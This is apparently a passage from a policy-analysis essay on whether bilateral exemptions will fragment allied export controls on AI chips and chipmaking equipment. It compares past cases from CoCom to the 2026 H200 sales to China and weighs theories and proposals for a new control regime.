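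The shortage of alternative suppliers could ease, partly because of the controls themselves. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where American restrictions encouraged foreign manufacturers to design satellites without American parts. American firms' share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. The United States' lead in research has also shrunk. CNAS (2020) put its share of global research and development at 28 per cent in 2017. The current shortage is therefore good evidence about the next few years but becomes weak over twenty.

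### Who could stop them

The United States can often stop an ally's company from selling, a power no ally has over American companies. Lind and Mastanduno point out that none of America's partners has anything like the foreign direct product rule.

The premise that nobody can stop a supplier is false for most allies but true for the United States and China. American law can slow China's chipmakers but cannot forbid them to export. If common control of AI chips breaks down in the next few years, it will most likely be because the United States sells what it has asked others to withhold.

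### The cases compared

The table counts an exemption as reciprocal if other suppliers could use it too, or if the recipient accepted controls in return. The last column lists the signs of fragmentation that appeared within ten years, whether or not the exemption caused them.

| Exemption | Form | Granted by | Alternative suppliers | Reciprocity | Signs of fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
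| CoCom sales to China, 1954–57 | Single sales | All members | Several countries | Open to every member | Diverging lists |
| CoCom sales under détente, 1970s | Single sales | All members | Several countries | Open to every member | Undercutting through illegal sales |
| CoCom's China Green Line, 1985 | Easier terms for one buyer | All members | Several countries | Open to every member | None clear |
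| Section 5(k) benefits, late 1980s | Relief for comparable controls | United States | A few neutral and Asian countries | Recipients adopted controls | None clear |
| Computer tiers, 1996 | Licence-free trade | United States | Japan and a few European firms | None required | Diverging lists |
| Nuclear trade with India, 2008 | Waiver for an outsider | All members | About six countries | Open to every member; India made promises | Disputed Chinese sales to Pakistan, close to a rival exemption |
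| Large drones, 2020 | Easier terms for a class of goods | United States | Several, including Türkiye and China | None required | Possible undercutting by Türkiye so far |
| AUKUS, 2024 | Licence-free trade | Each of the three governments | Varies by item | Recipients adopted controls | None so far |
| Items on parallel lists, 2024 | Relief for matching controls | United States | Several countries | Recipients adopted matching controls | None so far; lists converged |
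| Chipmaking equipment, 2024 | Carve-out for 33 countries | United States | One to three companies for some machines | None required | Undercutting of American suppliers |
| Gulf chip deals, 2025–26 | Quotas and named companies | United States | None at scale | Security terms and investment | None so far |
| H200 sales to China, 2026 | Single sales under published conditions | United States | None at scale | None for allied suppliers | None so far |

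Ten years have passed in six of these cases. Four of the six showed at least one sign of fragmentation, but none broke down completely, because decisions never moved to a competing body. Wassenaar does not count as one, since it replaced CoCom after the Soviet collapse.

None of the three American exemptions that required recipients to adopt comparable controls has so far shown any clear sign of fragmentation. This is encouraging but inconclusive, because governments willing to adopt controls were probably more cooperative to begin with, and two of the three exemptions date only from 2024.

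The equipment carve-out also shows that having few suppliers gives little protection when the suppliers themselves are exempt. Only a few companies make the most advanced machines, but several are in the 33 exempt countries.

### Shared threats and American leadership

One rival explanation is that common controls last as long as members agree about the danger and the United States leads them well. Mastanduno (1988), in *Trade as a strategic weapon*, examines how far American officials could win allied support for an embargo in the early 1950s. The Korean War made Western Europe more receptive to a broad embargo. When fear of attack eased, the United States led by compromise. It accepted a cut in CoCom's lists from 474 items to 252, and in exchange the allies tacitly agreed to better enforcement of the remaining controls.

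ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* adds that American influence rested on allies' trust in U.S. security guarantees, and contrasts that trust with the strain in those alliances today.

Cooperation among CoCom's members increased after 1989, when the threat was disappearing, which counts against this view. Kline and Hwang (2021), in *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, summarise an article by Cupitt and Grillot that attributes the increase to a growing sense of belonging to a liberal community. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is another exception. According to Hibbs, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in it throughout the Cold War because neither wanted more nuclear powers. Members evidently need to agree that a particular export is dangerous, but they don't need to be allies.

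For chips, this explanation predicts that allies will accept narrow controls on items with obvious military uses and resist wider ones. Lind and Mastanduno note that trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Netherlands and Germany also face no direct Chinese military threat. A serious crisis over Taiwan could change allies' views quickly, as the invasion of Afghanistan did in 1979.

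### Costs, promises and institutions

Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, starts from the problem that governments prefer to let others bear the cost of sanctions. The leading country must threaten or reward the others, and they must believe it will follow through. They are more likely to believe it when it adopts measures that are costly to itself or commits itself through an international institution, because backing down would then be embarrassing.

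Martin tested this on 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 and found that costly measures coincided with high levels of cooperation. One country's participation also made others' more likely. However, the estimates of how many countries would join were very imprecise, and their ranges included just one country joining.

On this theory, H200 sales should make allies less cooperative, because the sales reduce the cost the United States bears. Unpublished bilateral terms should also persuade allies less than a public commitment in a regime would, since Washington can change them without embarrassment. The MATCH Act would make American threats harder to withdraw but would do little to make American promises more reliable.

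More cooperation does not guarantee that controls achieve their purpose. Drezner (2000) reported that no statistical test had found sanctions more successful when more countries took part, and that at least four studies had found that cooperation was lowest in the successful cases. One possible reason is that governments need wide coalitions mainly against difficult targets. Even if allied controls converge, that will not show they are holding China back.

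### Control of bottlenecks

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global networks tend to develop hubs through which most traffic passes. A state with authority over a hub can collect information from it or cut others off, if its domestic institutions allow this. In their study of financial messaging, the United States could cut countries off only together with its allies. On the internet, it could collect information alone but lacked the domestic institutions to exclude other states.

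Farrell and Newman did not study chips in detail, but their two conditions, authority over the hub and the institutions to use that authority, fit the industry well. The United States meets both for AI chips because Nvidia is American and the Commerce Department has an established licensing system. For lithography, the hub is ASML, a Dutch company, so Washington needs either Dutch agreement or control of something ASML cannot replace, such as its California-made light sources.

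This theory therefore predicts that control of AI chips will hold even if allies are unhappy, and that disputes will concentrate on equipment. Farrell and Newman acknowledge Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's opposing view that such imbalances shrink as other hubs develop. The history of the satellite industry supports that view. The disagreement is largely about how long other hubs take to develop, and nobody knows how many years it would take to produce a Chinese or European substitute for the most advanced tools.

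### Exemptions as safety valves

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) reaches the opposite conclusion from the fragmentation argument. It studies escape clauses, which let a government suspend a trade commitment without breaking the agreement. Because governments cannot foresee how strongly their own industries will press for relief, they are more willing to sign an agreement that has an escape clause. The clause also lets them suspend a commitment in a difficult year and then return to the rules.

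The clause works only if using it costs something. In a simplified version of their model, let *p* be the political benefit of breaking the rule this year, *k* the cost of using the clause, and *V* the value of keeping the agreement. The government then has three choices:

- It obeys the rule if *p* is less than both *k* and *V*.
- It uses the clause if *p* is greater than *k*, and *k* is less than *V*.
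- It leaves the agreement if *p* is greater than *V*, and *k* is greater still than *V*.

Suppose *V* is 10. If *k* is 1, the government uses the clause in almost any year and the rule means little. If *k* is 5, it uses the clause only under strong pressure. If *k* is 15, it never uses the clause, but the agreement ends if *p* reaches 12 in any year.

Applicants for CoCom's general exceptions faced weeks of delay, scrutiny by competitors and a possible veto. This moderate burden may help explain how CoCom survived thousands of exceptions. A country that used the safety exception in the nuclear guidelines faced only complaints, and Russia stretched the exception. India's exemption had no end date after which the old rule would apply again, so it was not an escape clause in this sense.

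The American government collects a quarter of the value of H200 sales to China, so it makes money by using the exemption. Rosendorff and Milner's model would predict frequent use under these terms. The model also assumes that each country tolerates the other's escapes because it may need the clause itself, but allies have no matching right to sell China what Washington wants them to withhold. American chip exemptions therefore have the flexibility of an escape clause without the penalty for use and the reciprocity that are supposed to protect the agreement.

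The model may not fully apply to export controls, because it describes two identical countries exchanging trade concessions. A country can raise a tariff again after a bad year, but no one can take back the knowledge a buyer has gained from a lithography machine.

### How much the cases can prove

Twelve exemptions are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent. The United States granted or supported nearly all of them, often with the same allies, and officials in one regime knew what had happened in the others. If American behaviour caused both the exemptions and the fragmentation, adding more American cases would not reveal that.

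Historians and journalists have written far more about the cases that went wrong, such as Toshiba, the Siberian pipeline and India, than about the exceptions that CoCom approved routinely. Martin notes a similar problem in research on sanctions, where a case may never enter the data because no country took the lead and no sanctions followed. Likewise, the table includes no controls that governments abandoned in negotiations because they could not agree on exemptions. Including such cases would make exemptions look more useful.

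The most serious difficulty is that the table mixes two kinds of exemption. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India removed a common rule, so every member could then sell to India. When the United States exempts Dutch exporters from American law, they must still follow Dutch law, and no common rule changes. This kind of exemption may even strengthen cooperation by removing a dispute over jurisdiction.

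Most controls on AI chips are American, which limits how well the past cases predict their future. Europe and Britain list advanced chips too, but no regime has ever decided how many the UAE or Malaysia may buy, so there is no common policy for a UAE quota to break up. The Gulf states are also buyers, not suppliers, so the main risk in their deals is that chips leak to China, which is an enforcement problem. CoCom and the nuclear regime are better guides to the future of export rules for chipmaking equipment, because several governments control comparable equipment and have partly agreed on how to treat it.

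### A new regime for advanced computing

Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed a new regime of advanced democracies, which they call "CoCom's daughter", that would control exports to Russia, China and other authoritarian states. In 1987 the National Academies recommended a similar "community of common controls" and accepted that its members might have to restrict exports to a country that did not comply.

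Under a new regime, all members could bring rules into force on the same day. This would have helped after the United States announced its controls in October 2022. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Chinese companies stockpiled equipment before the allies introduced their own. Members could also notify each other when they refuse an export license, which parallel national lists do not require.

Lind and Mastanduno oppose the proposal because they think a formal regime would force countries to choose openly between Washington and Beijing. South Korea might decline to join, and the United States would then feel obliged to sanction it. Wolf and Weinstein also want the regime to cover human rights and secure supply chains, but Lind and Mastanduno expect agreement to weaken as aims are added. Their objection is strongest against a broad regime. A small agreement among the governments that control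 lithography and AI chips would raise the same diplomatic problem, but it would have fewer parties and a clearer military purpose.

Belfield instead suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of powerful AI systems. Governments would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique number, then add custody records and random audits, and later security features inside the chips.

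Published conditions that any country could meet would answer Malaysia's complaint that access depends on Washington's favour. But the plan requires the main suppliers to put common conditions ahead of their own deals, and the United States has been moving the other way. Belfield also accepts that the case for the plan would weaken if developers could train leading models with less computing power or on scattered machines.

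### Repair, pressure or bargaining

Repairing the existing regimes would be easier than building a new one. "Wassenaar minus one" has made no progress as a formal proposal, but governments could still agree to tell each other about refusals for the items on their parallel lists. The EU has taken a step in this direction with a 2025 recommendation that, according to Mariani, provides for member states to share information before they introduce new national controls. American participation is the weak point. CSIS reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many experienced negotiators, so the United States might struggle to take part even if it wanted to.

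Supporters of pressure on allies can answer that voluntary alignment has taken years while China kept buying machines. ASML earned 27 per cent of its revenue there in 2025. Canada tightened its law after losing licence-free trade in 1999, so pressure sometimes works. CSIS objects that a mandate from Congress is harder for allied governments to accept than a quiet negotiation, especially when the United States is also imposing tariffs on them.

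Allies also fear Chinese retaliation. CSIS links American pressure to the Dutch government's intervention in 2025 at Nexperia, which makes older types of chips. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages stopped production at Honda plants as far away as Mexico. Since 2023, the Netherlands and Japan have both controlled items that Wassenaar has not listed, so CSIS overstates its case in claiming that they cannot. The obstacles are mainly political, and pressure could make them worse. According to Kline and Hwang, Crawford and Lenway concluded from the pipeline dispute that coercing Europe would endanger long-term cooperation.

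Negotiating access bilaterally is the quickest approach and can take account of each country's circumstances. It suits buyers such as Qatar better than suppliers such as the Netherlands. A buyer can offer inspections and investment, and its deal does not require other suppliers to change their laws. When suppliers bargain bilaterally, each government wonders what the others received. Publishing the terms would reduce that suspicion, but the next government would then know what to ask for.

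### What to expect under different conditions

The cases do not support a general forecast that bilateral exemptions will destroy common control. They support narrower predictions, which depend on what governments do next:

| If | Then expect | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Washington keeps approving better chips for China while asking allies to give up sales | Allies to demand similar relief for their own companies | An allied government cites the American sales when it licenses equipment it had previously refused |
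| Congress requires allies to match American equipment controls | Lists to converge at first, and companies to look for ways around American parts | New Dutch and Japanese list entries before the deadline; later, orders for non-American light sources or components |
| Washington offers exemptions in return for matching controls and keeps its side of the bargain | Parallel lists to stay close together | Britain, Japan and the United States adopt the EU's 2026 additions with the same technical limits |
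| Governments keep parallel lists without exchanging refusals | Accidental undercutting | One government licenses a quantum computer for a buyer that another has refused |
| Chinese chipmakers begin exporting AI chips in large numbers | American quotas to lose value as a bargaining tool | A country with an American chip deal also buys tens of thousands of Chinese chips |
| Allies come to see China as a direct military threat | Fewer exemptions for China, even at a high commercial cost | Several governments withdraw existing permissions within months without American compensation |

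The prediction about American chip sales would be wrong if Washington kept approving sales of better chips for several years and allies still tightened their controls without asking for anything in return. That result would favour Farrell and Newman's emphasis on bottlenecks over Martin's emphasis on shared costs. If allies instead loosened their controls while China still could not make competitive machines, control of bottlenecks would turn out to matter less than the allies' willingness to cooperate.

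Mariani expects the United States and the EU to stay broadly aligned but to diverge on measures that Europeans see as part of a quarrel between Washington and Beijing. The table also suggests that controls on items whose military use is obvious to every supplier will probably last longest. The first controls that allies stop copying will probably be those that Washington relaxes whenever it needs a concession from Beijing.
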